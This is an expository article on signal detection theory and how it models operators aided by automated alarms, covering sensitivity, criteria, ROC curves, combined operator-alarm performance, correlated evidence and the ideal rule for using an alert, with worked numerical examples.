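# Signal detection theory in models of people aided by automated alerts

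## Detecting a signal as a statistical decision

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. A detector, which may be a person, a machine or a medical test, must decide whether each case contains some event. In the theory, the detector's errors depend on how well the evidence separates the event from its absence and how much evidence the detector requires before reporting the event. Psychologists use the theory to study hearing, vision and memory, and medical researchers use it to evaluate diagnostic tests. Since Sorkin and Woods published an analysis in 1985, researchers have also used the theory to model people who work with automated alerts, such as a pilot with a collision warning or a nurse with a patient monitor. In these models, the automated device is the aid and the person who makes the final decision is the operator. The models build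 on the theory of a single detector by treating both as detectors that judge uncertain evidence about the same event.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The theory assumes that the world is in one of two states, called signal when the event is present and noise when it is absent. The detector cannot observe the state directly but has evidence about it, which the theory condenses into a single number, x. This number is larger on average when a signal is present, but it varies from case to case in both states. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, give the example of an operator who reads temperatures from a cooling mechanism and has to decide whether it is working normally or failing. A failing system tends to run hotter, but some temperatures are common in both conditions, so even an operator who reads the gauge perfectly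 will make mistakes.

Two states and two responses make four outcomes. The response "signal" is a hit when a signal is present and a false alarm when it is not. The response "noise" is a miss when a signal is present and a correct rejection when it is not. The hit rate is the share of signal cases in which the detector responds "signal", and the false alarm rate is the share of noise cases in which it responds "signal". The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct rejection rate is one minus the false alarm rate.

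Each outcome also has a value, V, in money or in any other unit that the decision maker cares about. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best rule by comparing the average value of the two responses once x is known. The response "signal" is worth V(hit) if a signal is present and V(false alarm) if not, each weighted by its probability given x. The response "noise" is worth V(miss) or V(correct rejection), with the same weights. The first average is at least as large as the second when

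P(signal | x) / P(noise | x) ≥ [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)].

The left side holds the odds of a signal after the evidence. By Bayes' rule these equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of obtaining x from a signal divided by the probability of obtaining x from noise. Moving the earlier odds to the right side gives the rule in its usual form. The detector should respond "signal" when

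p(x | signal) / p(x | noise) ≥ β\*, where

β\* = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)].

The first factor of the optimal threshold β\* depends only on the base rate, the probability of a signal before any evidence. The second depends only on the payoffs, and compares how much better a correct response is than an error in noise cases with how much better it is in signal cases. Because the rule picks the response with the higher expected value for every x, no other rule that uses the same evidence can do better on average. A threshold on the likelihood ratio can also be justified without payoffs, because it gives the highest hit rate possible under a given ceiling on the false alarm rate.

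Suppose that 12% of the readings from failing cooling systems fall in the narrow band that contains the present reading, against 3% of the readings from healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the reading is evidence of failure. But if only one system in ten is failing, and a correct response gains as much in either state, then β\* is 9 and the operator should let the system run. The reading has raised the probability of failure from 10% to about 31%, still below 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, however, β\* falls to 1 and the same reading justifies a shutdown.

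Base rate and payoffs often call for opposite thresholds. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screening, where bombs are very rare, which calls for a high threshold, but missing one is disastrous, which calls for a low one.

### The equal-variance normal model

Deriving measurements from the rule requires a model of how x varies. In the standard model, x is normally distributed in each state, with the same standard deviation in both. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. When d' is 0, the distributions coincide and x gives no information about the state. The overlap shrinks as d' increases, and at d' = 2 it is much smaller but still present.

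It is convenient to put the zero of the scale halfway between the two means, at the point where the curves cross and x favours neither state. The noise mean then lies at −d'/2 and the signal mean at +d'/2. The detector responds "signal" whenever x exceeds a cutoff c, its criterion. A criterion of zero is neutral, a positive one is cautious, and a negative one is liberal. (Landy measures the criterion from the noise mean instead, which makes his values larger by d'/2.) With this choice of zero, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is simply x times d'. A threshold β on the likelihood ratio and a criterion c on the evidence are therefore two descriptions of one cutoff, and Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the conversion as

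ln(β) = c × d'.

The optimal criterion is then ln(β\*)/d'. Dividing by d' means that, for the same base rate and payoffs, a less sensitive detector needs a criterion further from neutral. This is because prior knowledge should count for more when the evidence is weak.

Nobody can observe d' or c directly in a person, but both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

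d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

In an example from Landy, an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and gives false alarms on 21 of 60 noise trials. These rates of 0.78 and 0.35 give d' = 1.17 and c = −0.20, which indicate moderate sensitivity and a slight bias towards answering "signal". The formulas fail if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a trial to the counts. This problem matters for alerts because an experiment with rare events can easily end with no false alarms or no misses.

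If the detector's criterion changes but its sensitivity does not, the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise or fall together. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion produces the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. For d' = 2, the curve runs through a hit rate of 46% with 2% false alarms, then 84% with 16%, then 98% with 50%. Greater sensitivity bends the curve towards the upper left corner, where every signal is a hit and there are no false alarms. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, prove that the slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding criterion, so the best operating point is where the slope is β\*. The area under the curve measures sensitivity independently of the criterion. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal case produces stronger evidence than a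 randomly chosen noise case, which is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect discrimination and about 0.92 when d' is 2.

Much of this model is assumed for convenience. Landy points out that the derivation of the likelihood-ratio rule uses only the two likelihoods and would hold for distributions of any shape. Normality and equal variance add a short formula for d' and ensure that the likelihood ratio rises steadily with x, so that a single cutoff is the best policy. If signals vary more than noise, the two curves cross twice, and the ideal detector should respond "signal" to both very high and very low values of x. Ashby and Wenger report that many measured ROC curves are lopsided, as a wider signal distribution would make them, although the curves keep the overall shape that a steadily rising likelihood ratio requires. For such cases, Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, recommends either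 a version of d' that allows unequal variances or the area under the curve.

A single hit rate and false alarm rate are not enough to test these assumptions, because the model has two free parameters and so fits any such pair perfectly, as Ashby and Wenger note. If the variances are unequal, a detector that only shifts its criterion will also appear to change its d'. A d' computed from one pair of rates therefore depends partly on untested assumptions, and differences of 0.1 or 0.2 deserve little weight.

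Other simplifications concern the situation more than the evidence. Calculating the optimal threshold requires knowing the base rate and payoffs, and Meyer and Kuchar also assume that events occur independently over time. The assumption that the world has exactly two states is harder to give up, because hits and false alarms cannot be counted without it.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

When payoffs are equal, the best policy is the one that produces the most correct responses. A detector with d' = 2 and a neutral criterion detects 84% of signals and gives false alarms in 16% of noise cases. Its accuracy is 84% at any base rate because it is equally likely to be right whether or not a signal is present.

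If signals make up 10% of cases, the optimal threshold is β\* = 9 and the ideal criterion is ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. At that setting, the hit rate drops to about 46% and the false alarm rate to about 2%, while accuracy rises from 84% to 93%. The first two rows of the table show the outcomes for 1,000 cases, 100 of them signals. The third row shows a detector with half the sensitivity at its own ideal criterion, and the last row shows a detector that ignores the evidence and never responds "signal".

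| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, neutral (c = 0) | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 | 84% |
| d' = 2, ideal (c = 1.10) | 46 | 54 | 16 | 884 | 93% |
| d' = 1, ideal (c = 2.20) | 4 | 96 | 3 | 897 | 90% |
| Never responds "signal" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% |

The detector in the second row has 38 fewer hits and 127 fewer false alarms than in the first, which is an improvement if all errors are equally serious. Its ability to tell signal from noise is identical in the two rows, although the hit rate alone would suggest that it had become much worse and accuracy alone that it had become better. The detector in the third row has half the sensitivity and finds about four signals in a hundred, yet its accuracy is higher than that of the neutral detector in the first row, because when signals are rare, a detector can achieve high accuracy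 mainly by seldom reporting one.

The cautious setting is not always correct either. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the neutral criterion is ideal. With each false alarm counted as one unit of harm, the first row then totals 287 units and the second 502.

Accuracy can misrepresent sensitivity even when signals are common. Wixted compares two people who take a memory test in which half of the faces are old and half are new. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The other recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%, for an accuracy of 74%. Both have a d' of 2, so they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well. The second person is less accurate because their criterion is −1, which means they accept a face on much weaker evidence.

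A similar ambiguity affects research on vigilance, the ability to watch for rare events over long periods. People in such tasks detect fewer targets as time passes, and researchers have often attributed this to fading attention. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object that a falling detection rate could come from lower sensitivity or from a more cautious criterion. The false alarm rate could distinguish the two, since it should rise if sensitivity drops and fall if the criterion becomes more cautious. But in many of these experiments, false alarms are so rare from the start that a fall could not be seen. Researchers then can't tell which explanation is right, and anyone studying an operator who watches for rare failures faces the same problem.

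### From radar receivers to human observers

Signal detection theory comes partly from statistics. Ashby and Wenger trace the distinction between false alarms and misses to the two types of error that Neyman and Pearson defined for hypothesis tests. They trace the terms "hit" and "false alarm" to wartime work on radar and sonar, in which a crew might have to decide whether a faint return was an enemy submarine that warranted a depth charge. Groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan worked out the general theory in the early 1950s, and first applied it to receivers. According to Nolte's *Theory of signal detectability* (1967), Peterson, Birdsall and Fox found in 1954 that the optimum detector is a device that forms the likelihood ratio.

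Psychologists at Michigan then applied the mathematics to people. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) reported two visual experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. The new theory treated the cutoff as part of the decision, which the observer could move when the payoffs changed, whereas the older view was that the senses have a fixed threshold below which a stimulus goes unnoticed. Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the standard text on the approach.

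Signal detection theory applies to more than the faint lights and tones it was first used to study. O'Brien and Feldman describe an experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky in which people saw a height, given as a number, and judged whether it belonged to a man or a woman. The numbers were easy to read, so the uncertainty came entirely from the overlap between the two categories. The measured sensitivity was consistent with the value the experimenters expected from the means and spread of the heights. An operator judging a gauge is in much the same position, able to read the value but unsure which state of the system produced it.

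The mathematics is the same whether the detector is a person or a machine. In a person, x is an impression that nobody else can observe, and the person has some control over the criterion. In an alarm, x is a sensor reading or a computed score, and an engineer has chosen the cutoff. Both have a hit rate and a false alarm rate, which are enough to calculate d' and c in the same units. Meyer and Kuchar therefore give the operator and the aid a sensitivity and a criterion each, which lets researchers compare the two directly and calculate how well they could perform together.

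## The 1985 analysis of operator and alarm as one detector

An operator and an aid each judge whether an event is present, and their two judgements must lead to one action. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe credit Pollack and Madans (1964) with the first study of this joint performance and Sorkin and Woods (1985) with the detailed analysis that followed. The main point of the 1985 analysis is that the setting that minimizes the alarm's own errors may not minimize the errors that the alarm and its user make together.

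### Two verdicts and one action

The crudest way to combine two detectors uses only their yes-or-no responses. One rule is to act only if both respond "signal", and another is to act if either does. With H for a hit rate and F for a false alarm rate, the "both" rule gives

H = H(aid) × H(operator) and F = F(aid) × F(operator).

Under the "either" rule, the pair misses a signal only when both detectors miss it, so

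H = 1 − [1 − H(aid)] × [1 − H(operator)] and F = 1 − [1 − F(aid)] × [1 − F(operator)].

Multiplying the rates this way requires conditional independence, which means that once the true state is known, the aid's errors do not help predict the operator's errors.

If an aid and an operator each have d' = 2 and a neutral criterion, each detects 84% of signals and gives false alarms in 16% of noise cases. The "both" rule lowers false alarms to 2.5% but also lowers hits to 71%. The "either" rule raises hits to 97% and false alarms to 29%. If signals make up half of all cases, each rule is right 84% of the time, the same as a single detector.

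The pair separates signal from noise better than either detector does alone, even though the second detector appears to contribute nothing. Under the "both" rule, the combined rates give a sensitivity (d') of 2.5 and a criterion (c) of +0.7, which is so cautious that the improvement is wasted. Under the "either" rule, the sensitivity is the same and the criterion is −0.7, which is too liberal by the same amount. Moving both detectors' criteria about half a unit in the liberal direction under the "both" rule corrects most of the excess caution and raises accuracy to 89%.

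Yes-or-no responses also discard information, because a detector that responds "signal" does not reveal whether its evidence was overwhelming or barely sufficient. If both detectors pass on their evidence in graded form, the best combined sensitivity is

d' = √(d₁² + d₂²),

a formula that Meyer and Kuchar take from Pollack and Madans's paper, *On the performance of a combination of detectors*. It follows from adding the two pieces of evidence after weighting each by its own sensitivity. The weighted sum is d₁² + d₂² higher on average for signals than for noise, and its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first by the second gives the formula. Two sources with d' = 2 could therefore reach 2.83, or 92% accuracy when signals and noise are equally common.

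Most alarms give only a yes-or-no response while the operator keeps graded evidence, so the attainable result lies in between. For an aid and an operator who both have d' = 1, Meyer and Kuchar calculate a maximum of about 1.3, compared with 1.41 when both provide graded evidence. The loss is modest in theory and may be hard to detect in practice. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010), people searched displays of simulated cells for an abnormal one, helped by aids that all had d' = 2. One aid answered yes or no on every trial and was right 84% of the time. The others added an "uncertain" category and were right on 90% to 96% of the trials where they gave a definite answer. All of the aids improved detection, but the graded aids' advantage over the binary one was only a trend.

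Performance also depends on the order in which the detectors report. In a parallel arrangement, each detector forms a verdict from its own evidence and sends it to a fusion centre, which combines the verdicts by some rule. In a tandem arrangement, one detector sends its verdict to the other, which makes the final decision from that verdict and its own evidence. Papastavrou and Athans, in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, prove that for two detectors the tandem arrangement is always at least as good. The last detector in a tandem can copy any fusion rule by forming a preliminary verdict of its own and applying the rule to both verdicts. It can often do better because it can combine the other detector's verdict with all of its own evidence, rather than with only a preliminary verdict. In the example with d' = 2, the best parallel arrangement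 is the one that reaches 89%. A tandem reaches 90% if the aid is neutral and the operator uses one criterion after an alert and another when there is none.

An operator with an alarm is a tandem of two detectors in which the person decides last. Papastavrou and Athans show that the better detector should not always have that position. In one of their examples, the team errs in 20% of cases when the better detector advises and in 21% when it decides, but at a different combination of base rate and payoffs the better detector should decide. The differences are small, and the example depends on unusual distributions. For normal distributions with equal variance, which most models of alerts assume, their numerical results always favoured having the better detector last, although they could not find a proof. These results suggest that an alarm that detects better than its operator should make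 the final decision, but in practice the person normally makes it.

### What Sorkin and Woods modelled

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) concerns automated factories, commercial flight decks and power plant control rooms. In each, an aid watches a process, compares current inputs with expectations about normal and abnormal conditions, and uses preprogrammed rules to decide whether something is wrong. The operator has what Sorkin and Woods call an alerted-monitor role. After an alert, the operator may analyse the input data, confirm or reject the aid's decision, and take any action needed.

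Their model describes the aid and the operator as monitoring "partially correlated noisy channels". A channel is a stream of evidence, and it is noisy because random disturbances mix with the information about the event. Two channels are partially correlated when they share some of these disturbances. For instance, if a control-room alarm and the operator's dial are connected to the same pressure sensor, a fault in the sensor will distort both channels. The operator may also hear an unusual vibration that the alarm cannot register, which provides some separate evidence.

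Sorkin and Woods call the operator and alarm together a signal detection system because the pair has the same inputs and outputs as a single detector. It takes in uncertain evidence about which of two states holds and decides whether the event is present or absent. An observer who didn't know how the two divide the work could still calculate a sensitivity and a criterion for the whole system by counting how often it acts when there is a signal and how often it acts when there is none. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) list as an advantage of the theory that it supplies a common metric for a human, a machine or the two working jointly. An engineer can put the alarm, the operator and the pair on one ROC plot and see whether the pair performs better than either alone.

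The model also relates the combined rates to the properties of the aid and the operator. In Meyer and Kuchar's notation, the sensitivity of the combined system is a function of five quantities: the sensitivities of the aid and the operator, their two criteria, and the correlation between their information. Although a single detector's d' does not depend on its criterion, moving the aid's criterion can change the combined d' because it changes how much the operator learns from an alert.

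Treating the operator and the aid as one detector measures how well they perform together, but it doesn't identify the cause of poor performance. A low combined hit rate may come from an aid set to alarm only on strong evidence, an inattentive operator, or an unsuitable rule for combining two good detectors. Each problem needs a different fix, and finding out which one is present requires measuring the aid and the operator separately.

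### Choosing the aid's criterion

Sorkin and Woods call the aid's decision parameter Ca. They say designers usually choose the Ca that optimises the aid's own detection and false alarm rates. Their analysis shows that this choice does not optimise the combined system, whose performance depends heavily on how Ca interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy.

An example with numbers that are not from the 1985 paper shows how this can happen. Suppose again that the aid and the operator each have d' = 2, that their errors are conditionally independent, and that half of all cases are signals. The operator follows the "both" rule, checking a case only after an alert and acting only if the check confirms it. The operator's criterion is always neutral. The table gives the results for 1,000 cases when the aid is neutral and when its criterion is one unit more liberal. In the last row, the additional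 alerts have reduced the operator's d' to 1.5.

| Aid's criterion | Operator's d' | Aid's own accuracy | Alerts to check | Combined hits (of 500) | Combined false alarms (of 500) | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 2 | 84% | 500 | 354 | 13 | 84% |
| Liberal (c = −1) | 2 | 74% | 739 | 411 | 40 | 87% |
| Liberal (c = −1) | 1.5 | 74% | 739 | 378 | 57 | 82% |

Judged alone, the liberal aid is clearly worse, since it gives a false alert in half of all noise cases. The operator checks the alerts and catches most of the false ones, but cannot recover a signal that the aid has missed. Switching to the liberal aid adds 57 combined hits and 27 combined false alarms. A strict aid, with its criterion one unit above neutral, would be as accurate alone as the liberal one, at 74%, but would lower the combined accuracy to 71%.

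With the operator's criterion fixed at neutral, combined accuracy peaks when the aid is about 0.8 units liberal, then declines as the aid becomes more liberal. An aid that raised an alert in every case would leave the operator to judge everything unaided, at 84% accuracy. Lehto and Papastavrou (1991), in *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model*, apply a similar analysis to product warnings, comparing a warning that is always present with one that appears selectively. In their model, selectivity always makes the warning more effective. A warning that is always present does not change the odds of danger, so it gives the reader no reason to move the criterion.

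Sorkin and Woods also found that the combined system may be confined to a narrow range of detection and error rates. One source of this limit is that an operator who looks only after an alert cannot detect more signals than the aid does. In the example, the combined hit rate cannot exceed 84% with the neutral aid or 50% with the strict aid, even if the operator confirms every alert. Training or incentives can move the operator's criterion, but they cannot raise the combined hit rate above the aid's. If an organisation needs to catch 95% of faults and its alarm catches 84%, instructions about how to handle alerts will not be enough.

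The benefit of a liberal aid depends on the operator's strategy. Suppose that the operator in the example also watches the process while the aid is silent, and adjusts optimally to the aid's output. Combined accuracy is then 90% with the neutral aid and only 88% with the liberal one. This operator treats the neutral aid's silence as evidence and can overrule it for a strong reason, so the aid's misses are no longer final. Making the aid liberal therefore lowers this operator's accuracy, although it helped the operator who waits for alerts. A designer who doesn't know which kind of operator will use the alarm cannot calculate its best criterion, even with perfect knowledge of the sensor.

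Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, reach the same general conclusion for drivers. They treat the driver and the warning device as independent decision makers who work as a team, and report that the best threshold for the warning generally differs from the best one for a single decision maker. Neither analysis implies that alarms should always be more liberal. Wickens and Colcombe read the 1985 paper as a warning against liberal alarms. In their summary, a person with an aid may outperform a person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. Their reading differs from the second row of the table because the table assumes that the operator never starts ignoring alerts, whereas people who receive many false alerts may come to ignore them.

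### Workload and the operator's sensitivity

In the last row of the table, combined accuracy is 82% with the liberal aid, lower than with the neutral aid, because the operator has 739 alerts to check instead of 500 and checks each one less well. The liberal aid's advantage disappears when the operator's d' falls to about 1.7, a drop of 15%. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers can make large improvements by adjusting the aid to the operator's workload.

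The evidence on whether more alerts impair people in this way is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots on a simplified cockpit task. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying the aircraft, while a small display in the corner showed other traffic. Every ten seconds a new aircraft appeared, and the pilots had to decide whether it would come within three miles of their own. An automated aid alerted them to likely conflicts, using a neutral criterion in one experiment and a liberal one in the other. With the neutral criterion, the aid detected 36 of 46 conflicts and gave false alerts for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. With the liberal criterion, it detected 42 of the 46 and gave 16 false alerts. Its accuracy was 75% in both cases, so the experiments come close to isolating the effect of the criterion.

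With the liberal setting, the pilots complied less readily with alerts, as one would expect after many false ones, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe had expected an aid with few misses to help in this way, because pilots can safely look away from the traffic while the aid is silent. They had also thought that interruptions from the additional alerts might offset the benefit, but in their data the benefit was larger.

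Colcombe's dissertation on the same kind of cockpit display found the opposite. Across four experiments, aids with higher false alarm rates led to larger tracking errors and less accurate working memory on the concurrent tasks. Alerts with an intermediate level of warning did not remove this impairment. Building a fixed penalty for extra alerts into the model would be rash when results from such similar displays conflict. Wickens and Colcombe describe earlier experiments on alert thresholds and concurrent tasks as ambiguous. Their own comparison was between two experiments rather than within one, and in both experiments more than half of the aircraft were on a conflict course. Real conflicts are far rarer, so a liberal alarm in actual use would produce many more false alerts for each true one than their pilots experienced.

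Alerts can also make an operator more sensitive. Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) extended the distributed model with a graphical method that constructs the team's ROC curve from those of its members, and tested it with six participants. According to Meyer and Kuchar's summary, the teams did better than either the person or the alerting system alone, and the data suggested that people may operate on two ROC curves, one when an alert is present and another when it is absent. A possible reason is that an alert makes people examine the evidence more carefully. If so, a calculation that assigns the operator one fixed d' will underestimate how well operators do when alerted, and may overestimate how well they do when the alarm is silent. Six people are too few to settle the size of the effect, but the finding challenges the convenient assumption in most of these models that an alert moves the operator's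 criterion without changing the evidence.

### The cost of shared evidence

All of the calculations so far assume that the aid and the operator make their errors independently. Sorkin and Woods assumed partial correlation instead, and this is usually more realistic, because alarms and people often depend on the same instruments. Let r be the correlation between the two sources of evidence once the true state is known. If both sources are graded and normally distributed with equal variances, the best combined sensitivity is given by

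d'² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²).

With r = 0 this is the earlier formula. For two sources of equal sensitivity d, it simplifies to d'² = 2d²/(1 + r). This follows from adding the two pieces of evidence, which doubles the distance between the signal and noise means. If the sources are independent, their random parts partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of √2. Shared disturbances do not cancel, so a correlation of r raises the factor to √(2 + 2r), which reaches 2 when the sources are identical.

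Two sources with d' = 1 have a combined sensitivity of 1.41 if they are independent, 1.26 if their correlation is 0.25, 1.15 if it is 0.5, and 1.07 if it is 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes more than 60% of the benefit of the second source. It also reduces the gain from the liberal aid in the table above. The liberal setting raises combined accuracy from 84% to 85% when the aid's and operator's evidence has a correlation of 0.5, compared with 87% when the evidence is independent. With correlated evidence, the aid's false alerts tend to occur in cases that also look like signals to the operator, who therefore rejects fewer of them.

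Correlation has a less intuitive effect when the sources are unequal. Suppose one has d' = 2 and the other d' = 1. If they are independent, their combined d' is 2.24. At r = 0.5 it is exactly 2, so the weaker source adds nothing. At r = 0.8 it is back at 2.24, because the sources share so much disturbance that an ideal observer can use the weaker one to estimate it and subtract it from the stronger one. The observer must then count a high reading from the weaker source as evidence against a signal. It is hard to imagine an operator treating an alarm that way, so for practical purposes correlation between an aid and a person lowers their combined sensitivity.

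Psychologists who study hearing meet the same problem in a single listener, who may have to detect a sound whose components arrive in several partially correlated channels. In *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, Sorkin and Dai (1993) recast this as a group of observers who pool their observations. An operator with an alarm is the smallest such group. Sorkin and Dai show how an ideal group's performance depends on the number of detectors, the correlation between their observations and how sensitivity is distributed among them.

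Even when two correlated sources are better than one, an operator has to know about the correlation to combine them properly. Someone who treats the sources as independent counts the shared evidence twice. If the sources are equally good and their correlation is r, the log likelihood ratio is then too large by a factor of 1 + r, so at r = 0.5 the evidence seems 50% stronger than it is. This doesn't reduce the number of correct decisions when signals and noise are equally common and errors are equally serious, because the neutral point stays the same. But when signals are rare, the operator acts on evidence that is too weak. Researchers have found that radiologists who receive advice from AI neglect correlation in a similar way.

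Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested the effect of shared information. Participants worked with an automated alarm to monitor a system for abnormal states while performing an easy or difficult tracking task. The experimenters made the information available to the person and the alarm dependent, partially independent or independent, and varied the response criteria of both. The combined system became less sensitive as the two sets of information became more dependent, which is the direction the formula predicts. In some conditions the alarm did at least as much harm as good, particularly when the two sets of information overlapped more, which Elvers and Elrif think is probably closer to real life.

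A more recent experiment tested whether correlation also changes how well people use an aid. Participants did a detection task with numerical evidence, with and without an aid. The aid's observations were correlated with the participant's own in one condition and uncorrelated in the other. A model in which the operator shifts between two cutoffs depending on the aid's response described behaviour accurately in both conditions, and the correlation did not affect how efficiently people used the aid overall. This is compatible with the earlier result. An aid that shares the operator's evidence adds less information, so a person can gain less from it even when using it as efficiently as any other aid.

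The choice of information for an alarm therefore deserves as much attention as the choice of its criterion. Under the formula for graded sources, an operator with d' = 1 would gain slightly more from an independent aid with d' = 0.7 than from an aid with d' = 1 whose evidence correlates at 0.5 with the operator's own. Tested alone, the second aid would perform much better than the first. Meyer and Kuchar note that their own figures assume uncorrelated information and so probably overstate what an alarm can add.

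## The ideal rule for using an alert

Treating the operator and the aid as one detector does not explain how the operator should use an alert. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) addressed this in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection*. In their model, the aid gives its result first, and the operator then judges the evidence by one criterion if there is an alert and by another if there isn't. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. The model specifies the best values for the two criteria, so researchers can use it to calculate how well an operator with a given aid could perform.

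### Deriving the two criteria

An alert changes the probability of a signal. Let H be the aid's hit rate and F its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a signal after an alert, which is the alert's predictive value, is

P(signal | alert) = H × P(signal) / [H × P(signal) + F × P(noise)].

The same rule is simpler when written in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of a signal by H/F, and silence multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). If an aid detects 80% of signals and gives false alarms in 20% of noise cases, an alert multiplies the odds by 4 and silence divides them by 4.

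The operator also has some evidence, x. If the aid and the operator are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio of x is the same whether or not there was an alert, because the alert affects only the odds that the operator starts from. The operator therefore faces the ordinary problem of a single detector, with a new base rate. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, obtain the two criteria by taking the formula for the optimal threshold β\* and replacing the base rate with the probability of a signal given an alert, or given silence. This gives

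β(alert) = β\* × F / H

β(silence) = β\* × (1 − F) / (1 − H).

The usual conversion, c = ln(β)/d', gives the position of each cutoff on the operator's own scale of evidence, where d' is the operator's sensitivity. Any aid that is better than chance has a higher hit rate than false alarm rate, so the first threshold is below β\* and the second is above it. The operator should therefore act on weaker evidence after an alert and require stronger evidence when the aid is silent.

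As with a single detector, this rule gives the highest expected value. It also lets the operator overrule the aid by rejecting an alert when x is low enough or acting without one when x is high enough.

### The gap between the criteria

Subtracting the logarithm of the first threshold from that of the second gives the ideal shift between them:

ln β(silence) − ln β(alert) = ln(H / F) + ln[(1 − F) / (1 − H)].

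β\* appears in both thresholds and cancels, and with it go the payoffs and the base rate. The operator's sensitivity never enters. The ideal shift depends only on the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate, a result that Meyer and Kuchar credit to Murrell's 1977 study of a visual search task. They state it for the "cutoff settings", but it holds only for the logarithms of the thresholds. The distance between the cutoffs on the operator's scale of evidence is the ideal shift divided by the operator's d', so an operator with half the sensitivity should move the cutoff twice as far.

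The ideal shift is zero for a worthless aid, so the operator should use the same criterion after an alert as during silence. The shift grows with the aid's sensitivity and is infinite for a perfect aid, because no evidence could justify overruling it. For an aid with a neutral criterion, the ideal shift is 0.8 when the aid's d' is 0.5, 1.6 when it is 1, and 3.3 when it is 2.

The aid's criterion determines how the shift divides between alerts and silence. A liberal aid raises many false alerts but seldom misses a signal, so the operator should adjust the threshold only slightly after an alert and more after silence. The reverse is true for a strict aid. If an aid has d' = 1 and a criterion one unit above neutral, an alert should lower the operator's log-threshold by 1.53 and silence should raise it by 0.30.

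Because the payoffs cancel, two operators who use the same aid should have the same shift, even if one worries more about misses and the other about false alarms. Their thresholds will differ by the same factor whether or not the aid has given an alert. An experimenter can therefore calculate the correct shift from the aid's records alone and compare it with the shift people actually make.

### A worked example

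Meyer and Kuchar illustrate the rule with an operator and an aid that each have d' = 1. The aid is somewhat liberal, with a criterion of −0.3. The penalty for a false alarm is half that for a miss, and signals and noise are equally common, so β\* is 0.5. Without an aid, the operator's ideal cutoff is ln(0.5), or −0.693.

At its criterion of −0.3, the aid detects 78.8% of signals and gives false alarms in 42.1% of noise cases. An alert therefore raises the probability of a signal from 50% to 65%, and silence lowers it to 27%. The ideal cutoff is −1.321 after an alert and 0.313 without one. An unaided operator should not act on evidence at −1, which is more typical of noise than of a signal, but an operator who has received an alert should. Evidence at zero, which favours neither state, justifies action only after an alert. At 0.5, the operator should act with or without an alert.

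To find out how well the pair performs, one has to average over the cases with and without an alert. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, gives the formulas. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and d' for the operator's unaided sensitivity, they are

combined hit rate = H × Φ(d'/2 − c(alert)) + (1 − H) × Φ(d'/2 − c(silence))

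combined false alarm rate = F × Φ(−d'/2 − c(alert)) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d'/2 − c(silence)).

In the first formula, the first term covers the signals that the aid detected and the second covers those it missed. The second formula splits the noise cases the same way. The combined d' follows from these two rates, as for any detector.

In the example, the operator responds "signal" to 97% of the signals that the aid detected and 57% of those it missed. In noise cases, the operator responds "signal" to 79% of the aid's false alerts and 21% of the cases where the aid was correctly silent. The combined hit rate is 88% and the combined false alarm rate is 45%, which gives a combined d' of 1.30. An unaided operator at the ideal cutoff would also detect 88% of signals, but with false alarms in 58% of noise cases. The aid's whole benefit here is a reduction in false alarms, so an evaluation that counted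 only detected signals would show no benefit.

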